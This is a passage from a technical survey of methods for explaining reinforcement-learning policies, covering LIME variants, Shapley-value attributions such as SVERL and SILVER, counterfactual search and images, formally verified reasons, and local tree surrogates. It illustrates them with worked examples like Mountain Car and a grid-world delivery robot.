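When nobody can write down the relations between features, a network can learn them. Lu and colleagues did this for their radar agent in a method they call DL-LIME. The agent's 16 state features are two coordinates and a tracking cost for each of five targets, plus a number that sets the penalty for exceeding the time budget. Distant targets have higher tracking costs, so a perturbed copy of the state that combines a distant target with a tiny cost is implausible.

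DL-LIME perturbs only the ten coordinates and the penalty. It then predicts the five costs using a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, which Lu and colleagues trained on states logged from the agent. To compare DL-LIME with ordinary LIME, they measured how far the surrogate's action was from the agent's. They also let the surrogates control the radar, fitting a new one at each of 50,000 time slots, and recorded the utility, a score that combines tracking and scanning performance.

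| | Agent | LIME | DL-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | – | 2.27 | 1.95 |
| Mean utility (× 10,000) | 4.39 | 4.01 | 4.49 |
| Time slots with the best utility | 48.57% | 11.20% | 40.23% |
| Seconds per decision | – | 0.42 | 1.70 |

The error fell by 14% and the running time quadrupled. It's hard to tell how good an error of 1.95 is, because the paper gives no unit. The five tracking times together should take up at most 90% of a 2.5-second cycle, or 0.45 seconds each on average. If the errors are in seconds, a surrogate that always predicted zero would have a lower error than either method.

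The error is also measured only at the explained state, not at the states around it. A surrogate that always returned the agent's action at that state would have no error there, but it would explain nothing. The measurement therefore doesn't establish that DL-LIME's coefficients are closer to the agent's true slopes.

DL-LIME's higher utility is not evidence that it approximates the agent well, although Lu and colleagues treat it as such. Utility measures how good the actions are, whereas fidelity measures whether they match the agent's. A perfect copy of the agent would score 4.39 under the same conditions, so DL-LIME's score of 4.49 shows that its actions differed from the agent's and happened to work better. This may be because fitting a line averages the agent's outputs over many similar states and so smooths out some of its errors. The agent still had the best utility in more time slots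 than DL-LIME did, so its lower mean probably comes from a minority of slots where it did much worse. An engineer looking for those errors would want an explanation that reproduces them.

Filling in the costs also changes what their coefficients mean, because a target's cost never varies independently of the other features in DL-LIME's copies. A linear model can't compute distance from two coordinates, but it can use the cost as a proxy because cost rises with distance. The finding that a target's previous cost matters most may therefore partly reflect how far away the target is.

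### Surrogates other than a line

A decision tree is the natural surrogate for action labels, and a line is the natural choice for margins. For the velocity rule, a tree with one question is better than a line. With 5,000 copies, the tree places the threshold within about 0.0001 of zero at widths of both 0.01 and 0.05, while the line's slope changes from 24.2 to 7.8. For the margin of the linear policy, a line is better because it recovers the margin exactly, while a tree can only approximate it with a step function.

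*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, which uses a local decision tree as its surrogate. A genetic algorithm repeatedly mixes and mutates copies of the input. It runs once to collect close neighbours that get the same decision and once to collect an equal number that get the other one. LORE then fits the tree to these neighbours and reads off the rule that covers the input, along with the rules that would reverse the decision with the fewest changed conditions. For the car at 0.01, it should return something like "velocity > 0: push right" and "velocity ≤ 0: push left".

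This search finds the boundary even when the input is far from it, but the neighbourhood then extends far from the input. It can produce impossible states because mutation draws each feature separately. It also takes roughly 10,000 queries to produce 1,000 copies, and the published version handles only two decisions.

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three data sets about income, criminal risk and credit. LORE's tree scored 0.993 for agreement with the black box on its own copies, against 0.904 for a tree fitted to nearby and random examples. Duplicating examples until both decisions were equally common raised the second tree's score to 0.965, so balancing the decisions may matter more than the genetic search. On the explained input itself, LORE matched the black box more often than LIME in six of nine comparisons and less often in three. Its reversal rules were much weaker, since changing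 an input as a rule prescribed reversed the black box's decision only about 59% of the time.

A hard threshold poorly describes a policy that changes gradually. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's NDT-LIME fits an ordinary tree to the copies, then converts it into a small neural network in which each yes-or-no question becomes a smooth transition. Gradient descent adjusts the network's thresholds and predictions together. With a neural network as the black box, NDT-LIME had a higher R² than the linear model on seven of their eight data sets. For California house prices, R² was 0.297 for the linear model, 0.890 for an ordinary tree and 0.960 for the neural tree. The exception was houses in Ames, Iowa, where R² was 0.865 for the linear model and 0.713 for the neural tree.

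The more flexible surrogate also gave less repeatable explanations. On images of handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations fell from 0.980 with the linear surrogate to 0.816 with the tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos describe the extra computation as modest and say that a reader can still trace a path through the tree. However, because the tree's transitions are smooth, an input near a threshold partly follows both branches. The path therefore only approximates the surrogate, which itself only approximates the black box.

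The surrogate can also be an equation. In *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models*, Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva (2020) evolved a formula on 1,000 copies of the input, much as Hein and colleagues evolved whole policies. They compared their method, GPX, with a tree and with LIME on 6,000 predictions from 20 data sets. For numerical outputs, the average error was 0.065 for the formula, 0.083 for the tree and 7.577 for LIME, though the difference between the formula and the tree was not statistically significant. For yes-or-no outputs, the formula agreed with the black box on 89.9% of copies, the tree on 85.2% and LIME on 65.8%. They scored each surrogate on the same copies they had fitted it to, which favours the more flexible forms.

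One formula predicts the price of a Boston house as (pupils per teacher)² × (nitric oxide level) / 28.39. It is short, uses only two of 13 features and is easy to differentiate. It also implies that larger classes and dirtier air make the house more expensive. Either the black box's predictions also rise with both features near this house, which would be strange, or the formula gets the prices roughly right but the slopes wrong. A small error is consistent with both.

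These tests didn't apply any of the three methods to a reinforcement learning policy, so it's uncertain how much of their gain would carry over to one. The methods are also hard to compare with other variants. Knab and colleagues found that about half of the LIME variants in their survey had no public code, and that many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME.

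## Dividing an action among state features with Shapley values

Shapley values give each state feature a share of the difference between the policy's output in one state and its output in a reference case, and the shares add up to the whole difference. LIME's slopes don't divide an action among the features in this way.

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a fair way to divide what the players of a cooperative game produce together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament where two parties hold 49 seats each, a third holds 2, and passing a bill takes a majority. Any two parties can pass a bill and no party can do it alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third. When Shapley values are applied to a policy, the state features are the players and the policy's output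 is what they produce together.

### The formula and a calculation by hand

Let *g*(*C*) be the output when only the features in the set *C* are known. With *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_*C* [ |*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *g*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *g*(*C*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *C* that leaves out *i*, and |*C*| is the number of features in it. The second bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *C* come before *i*.

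Take the linear Mountain Car policy from Kohler and colleagues, which pushes right at position −0.5 and velocity 0.01. As the reference, take a car at position 0.1 rolling left at −0.02, where the policy pushes left. A feature that is not "known" takes its reference value. The policy then has to be queried in four states:

| Known features | Position | Velocity | Margin, right over left | Pushes right? |
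|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | −0.02 | −1.48 | 0 |
| Position | −0.5 | −0.02 | −0.44 | 0 |
| Velocity | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Both | −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 1 |

Two features can be revealed in two orders, each with weight ½. For the action label in the last column, revealing position first leaves the output at 0, and then revealing velocity changes it to 1. In the other order, revealing position makes this change. Each feature therefore gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

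The order makes no difference for the margin because the margin is a linear function. Position gets 1.04 and velocity 1.17, which add up to the full difference of 2.21. Position has a positive Shapley value even though its LIME coefficient was −1.732, because moving right lowers the margin and this car is 0.6 to the left of the reference. Its position therefore raises the margin by 1.732 × 0.6.

The attribution depends heavily on the reference. If we instead use the car at position −0.4 and velocity −0.02, velocity gets all the credit for the action label.

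Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the whole difference in output.
- *Symmetry*: two features that always add the same amount get the same value.
- *Nullity*: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- *Linearity*: the values for a weighted sum of outputs are the weighted sum of the values for each.

Shapley values are linear in *g*, so subtracting one action's values from another's explains the margin between the two actions, as with LIME. The uniqueness result fixes the division only after someone has chosen *g*, and most of the disagreement is about that choice.

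### What it means to remove a feature

A policy needs a value for every feature, so unknown features must be filled in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three common ways to do this. The simplest takes the missing values from a single reference state, as above. Marginal replacement draws them from a set of logged states, regardless of the known features, and averages the policy's outputs. Conditional replacement averages only over states that agree with the known features.

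The last two give different answers when features are related. Suppose a log of ten Mountain Car states contains four with the car left of the valley floor and rolling right, four with it right of the floor and rolling left, and one for each of the other two combinations. The policy is the velocity rule, and the car is currently on the left, rolling right. The chance of a push to the right is 0.5 when neither feature is known and 1 once the velocity is known.

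Under marginal replacement, knowing the position leaves the chance at 0.5, so velocity gets 0.5 and position gets zero. Under conditional replacement, knowing that the car is on the left raises the chance to 0.8, because the car is rolling right in four of the five logged states on that side. Position gets ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.15, and velocity gets the other 0.35. Position gets credit even though the rule never uses it, because it helps predict what the rule will do.

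Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional replacement. They argue that marginal replacement can create impossible states, for which the policy's output is meaningless. They also argue that a network usually makes some use of every input, so guaranteeing a value of zero for unused features matters little. The second argument is less convincing for a symbolic policy, which may ignore some features entirely. Despite the impossible states, marginal replacement is better for finding out which features a policy uses to compute its action, while conditional replacement is better for finding out which features would help an observer predict it.

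### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted linear regression can produce all the Shapley values at once. They call the method Kernel SHAP and describe it as "Linear LIME + Shapley values". It works as follows:

1. Choose sets of known features.
2. For each set *C*, estimate *g*(*C*) by filling in the unknown features from reference states and averaging the policy's outputs.
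3. Describe each set by one input per feature: 1 if the feature is known, 0 if not.
4. Fit a linear model to the estimates. Its coefficients are the Shapley values.

LIME with its default bins also uses inputs of 0 and 1. The differences are in the penalty, which Kernel SHAP drops, and in the weights. For *M* features, a set *C* gets the weight

(*M* − 1) / [ (*M* choose |*C*|) × |*C*| × (*M* − |*C*|) ].

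The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, so the linear model must match the policy exactly in the reference case and in the state itself. In the hand calculation, the two values for the action label must therefore add up to 1. Both one-feature sets have an output of 0, so the regression then minimises φ₁² + φ₂², which again gives 0.5 each.

LIME gives less weight to copies further from the state. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so a set with one known feature counts as much as a set with all but one. With 16 features, each of these sets counts about 3,400 times as much as a set of eight. The explanation is local because it concerns the output in one state, but the queries may be far from that state. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual weights and penalty don't recover Shapley values, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports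 that the choice of weights significantly changes how much credit each feature gets for nonlinear effects.

Standard Kernel SHAP uses marginal replacement. Computing conditional values requires a model of how the features depend on one another, which packages such as *shapr* (2025) provide.

### Behaviour, return and predicted return

A classifier has one obvious output to divide. An agent has at least three, and Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that earlier applications had not examined what their Shapley values meant for an agent. Several of those studies had simply run the SHAP package on a value function. The 2023 paper introduced a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), and the 2025 paper extended it. SVERL defines a separate *g* for each of three targets:

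- *Behaviour* is the probability of an action. *g*(*C*) is the average probability over the states the agent visits that match the known features.
- *Outcome* is the return the agent actually gets. *g*(*C*) is the return if the agent has to choose with only the features in *C* whenever it is in this state, and acts normally everywhere else.
- *Prediction* is an estimate of the return, such as the output of a value network. *g*(*C*) is the average estimate over matching states, and the agent's behaviour never changes.

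The last two differ because hiding a feature from the agent may change its actions and therefore the return it receives, while hiding the feature from someone who estimates the return changes only the estimate.

The 2025 paper illustrates this with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles, and the car turns left and reaches its destination. Each action has a reward of −1, and arriving adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would have led to a route of the same length, but a right turn at the second would have taken the car off the map, for a return of −1.

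The car visits the two junctions equally often. With neither feature known, it would turn right with probability 0.5. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the junction and hence the turn, so the two features share the credit equally in every case:

| Value for each feature | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn taken) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | +2.5 |
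| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right, doesn't change the return, and lowers the estimate of the return from 8.5 to 8. All three effects are correct. At the second junction, a car that couldn't see the sign would have to guess which way to turn, and its average return would be 4 instead of 9. Each feature gets half of that difference.

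Conditional replacement again gives the distance as much credit as the arrow, even though the car only follows arrows. If the car's choices when information is missing depended only on the arrow, the arrow would get 0.5 for behaviour and the distance would get zero.

The contrast between prediction and outcome values is starker in tic-tac-toe. An optimal agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its predicted return is zero in every position. Applying SHAP to the agent's value function therefore gives every square a prediction value of zero, which wrongly suggests that no square matters. In a position where the agent must block a winning line, the outcome values correctly identify the opponent's two marks.

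Outcome values can also be negative. In a taxi game, Beechey and colleagues found that, before the pick-up, knowing the passenger's destination lowered the return. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting is more likely to drive to the wrong place. This finding applies to an agent with missing information, so it is not a reason to remove the destination from an agent that sees everything.

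SVERL's outcome values come closest to what people usually mean by a feature being important to an agent. They are also the hardest to compute, because finding out how much reward the agent gets with features hidden requires running the agent or learning a new value function. The behaviour values are the relevant ones for explaining why the agent chose a particular action.

### From local values to a readable policy

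Averaging each feature's Shapley values over many states does not give a useful summary of a policy when the values explain behaviour or prediction. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average over the states the agent visits is exactly zero for every feature, because the values measure deviations from an average over those same states.

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, use the local values differently, to build a symbolic policy. Their method, now known as SILVER, has five steps:

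1. Run a trained network and compute the Shapley values of the features in each state it visits. The values for one state form a vector.
2. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find vectors about equally far from both centres.
4. Look up the states that these vectors came from, and treat them as lying on the boundary between the two actions.
5. Fit a linear equation to those states. The sign of the equation gives the action.

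They tested it on networks trained with DQN, PPO and A2C (another policy-based method), in a two-action Mountain Car and in CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. For the DQN in CartPole, the result was

*f* = −0.5*x* − 0.687*x*′ − 1.09θ − θ′ − 0.018,

where *x* and *x*′ are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and θ′ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The cart pushes left if *f* is positive and right otherwise. All three CartPole equations reached the maximum reward of 500 in ten test episodes. In Mountain Car, the equations from PPO and A2C scored better than their networks and the one from DQN slightly worse, and all three varied less between episodes.

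The printed Mountain Car equation from DQN, *f* = 0.013*x* − *x*′ + 0.0033, is almost the velocity rule. The one from PPO, *f* = 0.35*x* − *x*′ − 0.3, is negative in every possible state when *x* and *x*′ are in the simulator's own units, so the car would always push right and never reach the flag. The same is true of the equation from A2C. Presumably the equations apply to rescaled features or contain a misprint, and in either case a reader can't use them as printed.

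It's also unclear how much the Shapley values contribute, because Li and colleagues compared their equations with the original networks but not with a linear equation fitted directly to the networks' actions. Fitting one would take much less computation.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, October 2025) extends the method to two Atari games, MsPacman with 9 actions and RoadRunner with 18. With so many actions, a state may lie near several clusters, so distances between vectors no longer show which action the state belongs to. Qian and Zhao therefore label each boundary state with the action the policy network takes there, then fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the labelled states. Since the input is a stack of images, a neural network first compresses it to 16 numbers, which serve as the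 state features.

They score each surrogate on fidelity, here the percentage of states in which it picks the same action as the network, and on reward. The two came apart in both directions:

| Surrogate | Game | Fidelity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, from PPO | MsPacman | 82.9% | Low |
| Decision tree, from DQN | RoadRunner | 54.7% | Slightly better than the network's |

Fidelity counts every state equally, but a few decisions may determine a game's outcome. A surrogate that agrees with the network along every corridor but turns the wrong way near a ghost can have high fidelity and a poor score. When several actions have nearly the same effect, choosing a different one from the network barely affects the score. These are plausible reasons, though Qian and Zhao don't test them.

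The RoadRunner tree may be a good policy to deploy, but it explains the DQN poorly because it chooses a different action from the DQN in almost half of all states. The DL-LIME surrogate for the radar agent, which had higher utility, raised the same problem.

The surrogates are also trained on very little data, with one boundary state for each pair of actions, or 36 states for MsPacman and 153 for RoadRunner. The linear regression, which was generally the weakest surrogate, predicts the number of an action and rounds down, although the numbering has no meaningful order. A similar objection applies to the Shapley values if they come from averaged action numbers, as in the formula that both SILVER papers give for deterministic policies. Beechey and colleagues had already warned that such averages are meaningless for discrete actions. With two actions numbered 0 and 1, the average is the probability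 of action 1, so the problem arises only with three or more actions.

The Atari trees aren't easy to understand either. A typical node tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the 16 features have no explicit meaning. They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out the MsPacman tree's action in four trials and to rate their trust in it. Working out the action measures simulatability, but someone could get every answer right without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

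### Costs, and when to prefer Shapley values to LIME

Computing exact Shapley values requires *g* for every set of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. The radar agent's 16 features form 65,536 sets. With 100 reference states for each set, one explanation would take about 6.6 million queries, compared with the 10,000 that Lu and colleagues used for LIME. Kernel SHAP samples the sets instead, which keeps the number of queries manageable but adds sampling error.

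Conditional values take even more computation, because each set of features requires an average over the states that match it. Beechey and colleagues describe a small Minesweeper game, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as near the limit of exact calculation. In Mountain Car the features are continuous, so hardly any logged states share exactly the same velocity, and calculating conditional values requires a model of the distribution.

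FastSVERL, the method in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025), trains one network to estimate *g* for any state and set of features, and a second to output the Shapley values. After training, an explanation takes a single pass through the second network. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training took about 1.9 million updates in total, but nobody can calculate the true values there to check the result. Errors in the first network also carry over into the second. For behaviour values, replacing the first network with single sampled states removed that source of error and roughly halved the training time in the small game.

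Shapley values are the better choice when the features' contributions must sum to the total difference from a stated reference, for example to show how much of the preference for pushing right comes from velocity and how much from position. They also help where small changes to the state do not change the policy's output. For the velocity rule, LIME gave velocity a weight of zero in a narrow neighbourhood, whereas Shapley values attribute the whole difference to velocity when the reference is a car rolling left. They also suit features such as the squares of a board, where a slightly different value means little.

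LIME is better for questions about small changes, such as whether a bit more speed would strengthen the preference or how far the velocity could fall before the action flips. It also needs less computation when there are many features.

Both methods involve arbitrary choices. LIME requires a neighbourhood, Shapley values require a reference and a replacement rule, and both may query the policy in states that cannot occur. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and ask researchers to report theirs. They cite Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

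Both methods also give each feature a single number, which hides how the features combine. In the hand calculation, position and velocity each got 0.5 because the push to the right required both, so changing either one back to its reference value would change the action. Each would also have got 0.5 if either had been enough alone, but then changing only one back would not change the action.

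## Explaining an action by nearby alternatives and later steps

Nearby states show what would have changed the action, and later steps show what the action is for, neither of which feature weights show.

### Searching for the nearest change of action

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) answers the first question by querying the policy in one state after another, without fitting a surrogate. It needs a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and states made up of discrete features. The user marks each feature as numerical, such as a row number, or categorical, such as a colour. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical features, plus 1 for every categorical feature that differs. Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is 1.

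The explanation of an action in state *s* has two parts:

- The *robustness region* is the connected set of states around *s* in which the policy takes the same action. A chain of neighbours links each of them to *s*, and the action never changes along the chain.
- The *minimal counterfactuals* are the states closest to *s* in which the policy takes a different action.

One search finds both:

1. Put *s* in a queue.
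2. Take the first state from the queue and query the policy.
3. If the action is the same as in *s*, add the state to the region and put its new neighbours at the end of the queue.
4. If the action differs, record the state as part of the boundary and do not search beyond it.
5. Repeat until the queue is empty. The boundary states closest to *s* are the minimal counterfactuals.

If every combination of feature values counts as a state, the search can't miss a minimal counterfactual. Every state before it on a shortest path from *s* is closer to *s*, so the policy takes the original action there and the search continues.

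Suppose a delivery robot moves on a grid with four columns and three rows. A third feature records whether it is carrying a parcel, which makes 24 states. The robot's policy ignores the row:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a parcel | right | right | right | up |
| Without a parcel | up | left | left | left |

The robot is in column 2 of the bottom row with a parcel, and it goes right. This state has four neighbours: one column to the left, one column to the right, one row up, and the same cell without the parcel. Only the last has a different action, so the single minimal counterfactual is "if it had no parcel, it would go left". The full search also finds the region, which is the nine states with a parcel in columns 1 to 3, and its boundary of 12 states, three in column 4 and nine without a parcel. The search therefore takes 21 queries. It shows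 that the row never matters and the column matters only once the robot reaches column 4.

In general, the search takes one query for each state in the region and on its boundary. A shorter version stops at the distance of the nearest counterfactual, which takes five queries here. Even this version takes many queries when there are many features and the nearest counterfactual is several steps away. With 16 numerical features, as many as the radar agent had, about 335,000 states lie within five steps of a given state.

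Mountain Car's features are continuous, so the user would first have to divide them into steps. With steps of 0.01 for position and 0.001 for velocity, the car at position −0.4 and velocity −0.02 is 21 steps from the nearest state in which the velocity rule pushes right. The shorter search would find that state with 925 queries. These step sizes treat a change of 0.01 in position as equal to a change of 0.001 in velocity. For a policy that uses both features, other step sizes could make a different state the nearest one, so the search is exact only for the distance the user chose.

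### How the regions change during training

Elashkin and Grumberg applied the search to a DQN in Taxi, a game where a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and takes them to another. They compared the network before training, halfway through and at the end. The table gives the action and the region size in two states.

| State | Untrained | Halfway | Fully trained |
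|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi at the passenger's landmark | north, into a wall (9 states) | pick up (3 states) | pick up (3 states) |
| Taxi on its way to the passenger | – | north, the wrong way (1 state) | south (125 states) |

For the pick-up, the three states differ only in the passenger's destination, which is irrelevant at that moment. Moving the taxi by one cell, or the passenger to another landmark, changes the action. For driving south, the region grew to a quarter of all 500 states. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training shrinks the regions for actions that require precision and enlarges the regions for general navigation. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on two states and one network.

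The size of a region also doesn't show whether the action is good. In MiniGrid, another navigation game, a PPO agent moved forward in a state whose region had only two members. Elashkin and Grumberg call this decision brittle, but they take the three-state region in Taxi as a sign of precision. Even a good policy must change its action somewhere, and regions near that change may be small. To tell brittleness from precision, someone has to check whether the new action in the neighbouring state makes sense.

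A region may include impossible states. In Taxi, 96 of the 500 states never occur in play, and the search doesn't exclude them.

### Counterfactual images

A video-game frame has thousands of pixels, so changing them one at a time is not a useful way to search for an alternative frame. Imperceptible noise may be enough to change a network's action, but would explain nothing to a person. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a second network to generate the alternative frame. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes their method as the first to generate counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents.

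The drawing network, or generator, learns to redraw a frame from a 16-number summary of it and the agent's action probabilities. Another network is trained to predict the action probabilities from the summary, while the summary is adjusted to make that prediction fail. The generator must therefore rely on the probabilities for whatever in the frame relates to the action.

To make a counterfactual, the program changes the agent's internal representation of the frame as little as possible until the agent favours the other action. It then gives the generator the new probabilities and the old summary. In one Space Invaders result, an enemy disappears from the frame, and the agent's action changes from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

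This procedure does not enforce the rules of the game. In the submarine game Seaquest, the generator once drew two submarines, although no training frame contained more than one. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanish, because a few wrong pixels add little to the training error. Olson and colleagues reduced this problem by ignoring errors in pixels that were already almost right.

A more serious weakness is that the procedure doesn't check whether the agent would take the other action if shown the new frame. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) presents a later generator that changed agents' decisions as intended more often while altering less of the frame.

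Olson and colleagues asked 30 people without expertise in machine learning to rate the realism of real Space Invaders frames and their generated ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The real frames averaged 4.97 and the generated ones 4.00. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was almost a whole point, so this is weak evidence that the images look equally real.

In a second study, 60 people had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent couldn't see its own ship, yet scored about as well as the other. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactuals, and the other half saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently, taken from a log of 25 million frames.

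| | Generated frames | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent from video alone | 57% | 63% |
| Identified it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the exact flaw | 60% | 17% |

The real frames were plausible but often differed from the original in many ways, which confused people. A slightly unrealistic image that changes one thing may therefore be more useful than a real one that changes many. The comparison somewhat favours the generated frames, because Olson and colleagues set the generator to make more visible changes for the flawed agent than for most of their other agents. Participants also relied on highlights and a summary chart of their own answers.

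Participants in the user study of *GANterfactual-RL* understood the agents' strategies better with counterfactual images. But they were not satisfied with the explanations, and the images did not help them judge how much to trust each agent.

In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) train a network that produces one map of the frame for each action, highlighting the pixels that push the agent towards that action and away from the others. Two maps can then explain why the agent went left rather than right, without drawing a new scene. But to train and test the maps, they replace the unhighlighted pixels with background, so the agent again has to respond to frames that the game would never show.

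*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers had so far applied counterfactuals to reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Reasons with a proof

A counterfactual gives a change that would alter the action, and a complementary kind of explanation gives features that are enough to guarantee it. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines a reason for an action as a set of features which, if kept at their present values, make the network take the same action for all possible values of the other features. A reason is minimal if removing any feature would make it no longer a reason.

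In the delivery example, the parcel and the column together are a minimal reason for going right, and the row is irrelevant. The parcel alone is not enough, because a robot with a parcel goes up in column 4, and neither is the column alone. The minimal counterfactual involved only the parcel because it covered only the nearest states, whereas a reason has to hold in every state.

If changing a set of features can alter the action, every reason must include at least one feature from that set. Here, changing either the parcel or the column alone can alter the action, so every reason must include both.

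To find a minimal reason for a neural policy's action, a program starts with all the features and tries to remove them one by one. Each time, a verifier, a tool that proves statements about networks, checks whether any state with the same values for the remaining features leads to a different action. The program removes the feature only if the verifier proves that no such state exists. This takes only one check per feature, but each check may be very hard, and its worst-case difficulty depends on the class of policy. For neural networks the check is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

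Bassan and colleagues extend the definition to a sequence of steps. An agent's position and move determine its next position, so fixing the position once may settle several later actions. In one run of eight moves on a grid, with eight features per step, 5 of the 64 feature values were enough to force all eight moves. These values gave part of the agent's location at the start and the reading of one obstacle sensor at the sixth step.

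They tested this on PPO agents for a grid world and for a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot, in runs of up to 14 steps:

| | Grid world | TurtleBot |
|---|---|---|
| Features per step | 8 | 9 |
| Network (two layers) | 8 units each | 32 units each |
| Average size of the smallest reason | 7 values | 5 values |
| Average time to find it | 39 seconds | 267 seconds |
| Runs solved within the time limit | 99.7% | 96.8% |

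The time limit was three hours for each step in the run, and the averages exclude runs that exceeded it. Dahlin and colleagues' Mountain Car network is about as large as the TurtleBot networks. These experiments therefore show that the method works for small controllers, and Bassan and colleagues leave larger systems to future work.

The proof guarantees the action for all values of the free features within their declared ranges, including combinations that can't occur. A reason for a single action may therefore include a feature that matters only in impossible states. In the multi-step version, the rules of movement exclude some of these states. The guarantee holds only at the exact values of the fixed features, so a proof that a velocity of 0.01 forces a push to the right doesn't cover a velocity of 0.009. The proof also doesn't show that the action was sensible, because it is about the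 network and not the task.

Feature weights are a poor substitute for such a proof. Bassan and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to select as many features as the smallest reason contained, then checked whether those features guaranteed the action. For single actions, LIME's features did so in 15% of grid-world cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, while SHAP's did so in 2% and 23%, respectively. For longer runs, neither method exceeded 2.1%. The test was strict, because a set of the smallest possible size can't include an unnecessary feature and still guarantee the action, and neither method is designed to find sufficient sets. Still, the results show that readers shouldn't assume the three most important features were enough to determine the action.

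### Laying out the next decisions

None of these explanations shows what the action is for. The most direct way to find out is to run the policy forward in a simulator. In Mountain Car, which has no randomness, the velocity rule pushes left 36 times from the example state, then right 39 times, and the car reaches the flag. This sequence shows that the first push left helps the car build up speed for the climb to the right.

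Where the environment is random, there are many possible futures. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, summarise them in a tree. Unlike a decision tree, it has actions at its nodes and no tests. Construction starts with, say, 1,000 copies of the current state:

1. Take the policy's action in the current state, which becomes the root of the tree.
2. Simulate one step for every copy. Chance sends the copies to different states.
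3. Group the copies by the action that the policy takes next, and make each group a branch. Merge a small group into another if the policy's Q-values suggest that the other action would cost little.
4. Repeat for each branch until it reaches a set depth or contains too few copies.

Each node shows an action, the probability of reaching the node, the estimated value and examples of the states that lead to it. All these states can follow from the present one, at least in the simulator, so the method avoids LIME's problem with impossible copies.

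One of their agents decides the order in which five cities start vaccinating during an epidemic. The tree showed that the agent's policy favoured cities with many people still susceptible, where a vaccine would have time to work, rather than starting with the most heavily infected cities. In a second task, an agent defending a computer network mostly kept scanning one part of it and cleaned a workstation only after detecting malware.

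To measure fidelity, Mern and colleagues restricted the agent to the actions in the tree. In the vaccine task, its average score fell by 1.6%, compared with 23.0% when a LIME model replaced the network. However, the restricted agent still used the original network to choose among the tree's branches, while the LIME model chose actions without it. The 1.6% drop shows that the tree left out few important actions, but it doesn't show that a person could use the tree to predict the agent's actions.

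Randomness makes the trees less accurate. In a small grid world, restricting the agent to the tree did not lower its score when every move succeeded, but lowered it by 4.4% when moves succeeded 90% of the time and by 8.0% when they succeeded 70% of the time.

### Intermediate goals

A tree of single actions becomes unwieldy over a long horizon. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) instead looks for *strategic states*, which the agent seems to be heading for. The method collects the states within a fixed number of moves of the current one and computes the most likely path between every pair under the policy. It then groups states connected by likely paths. In each group, it picks states that lie on many of the paths leading out of the group, preferring states that are far apart.

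In a grid of four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost perfectly, and the strategic states were the doors. In a game with a locked door, the strategic states included facing the key and picking it up. When the door was unlocked, the agent faced the door and went through it.

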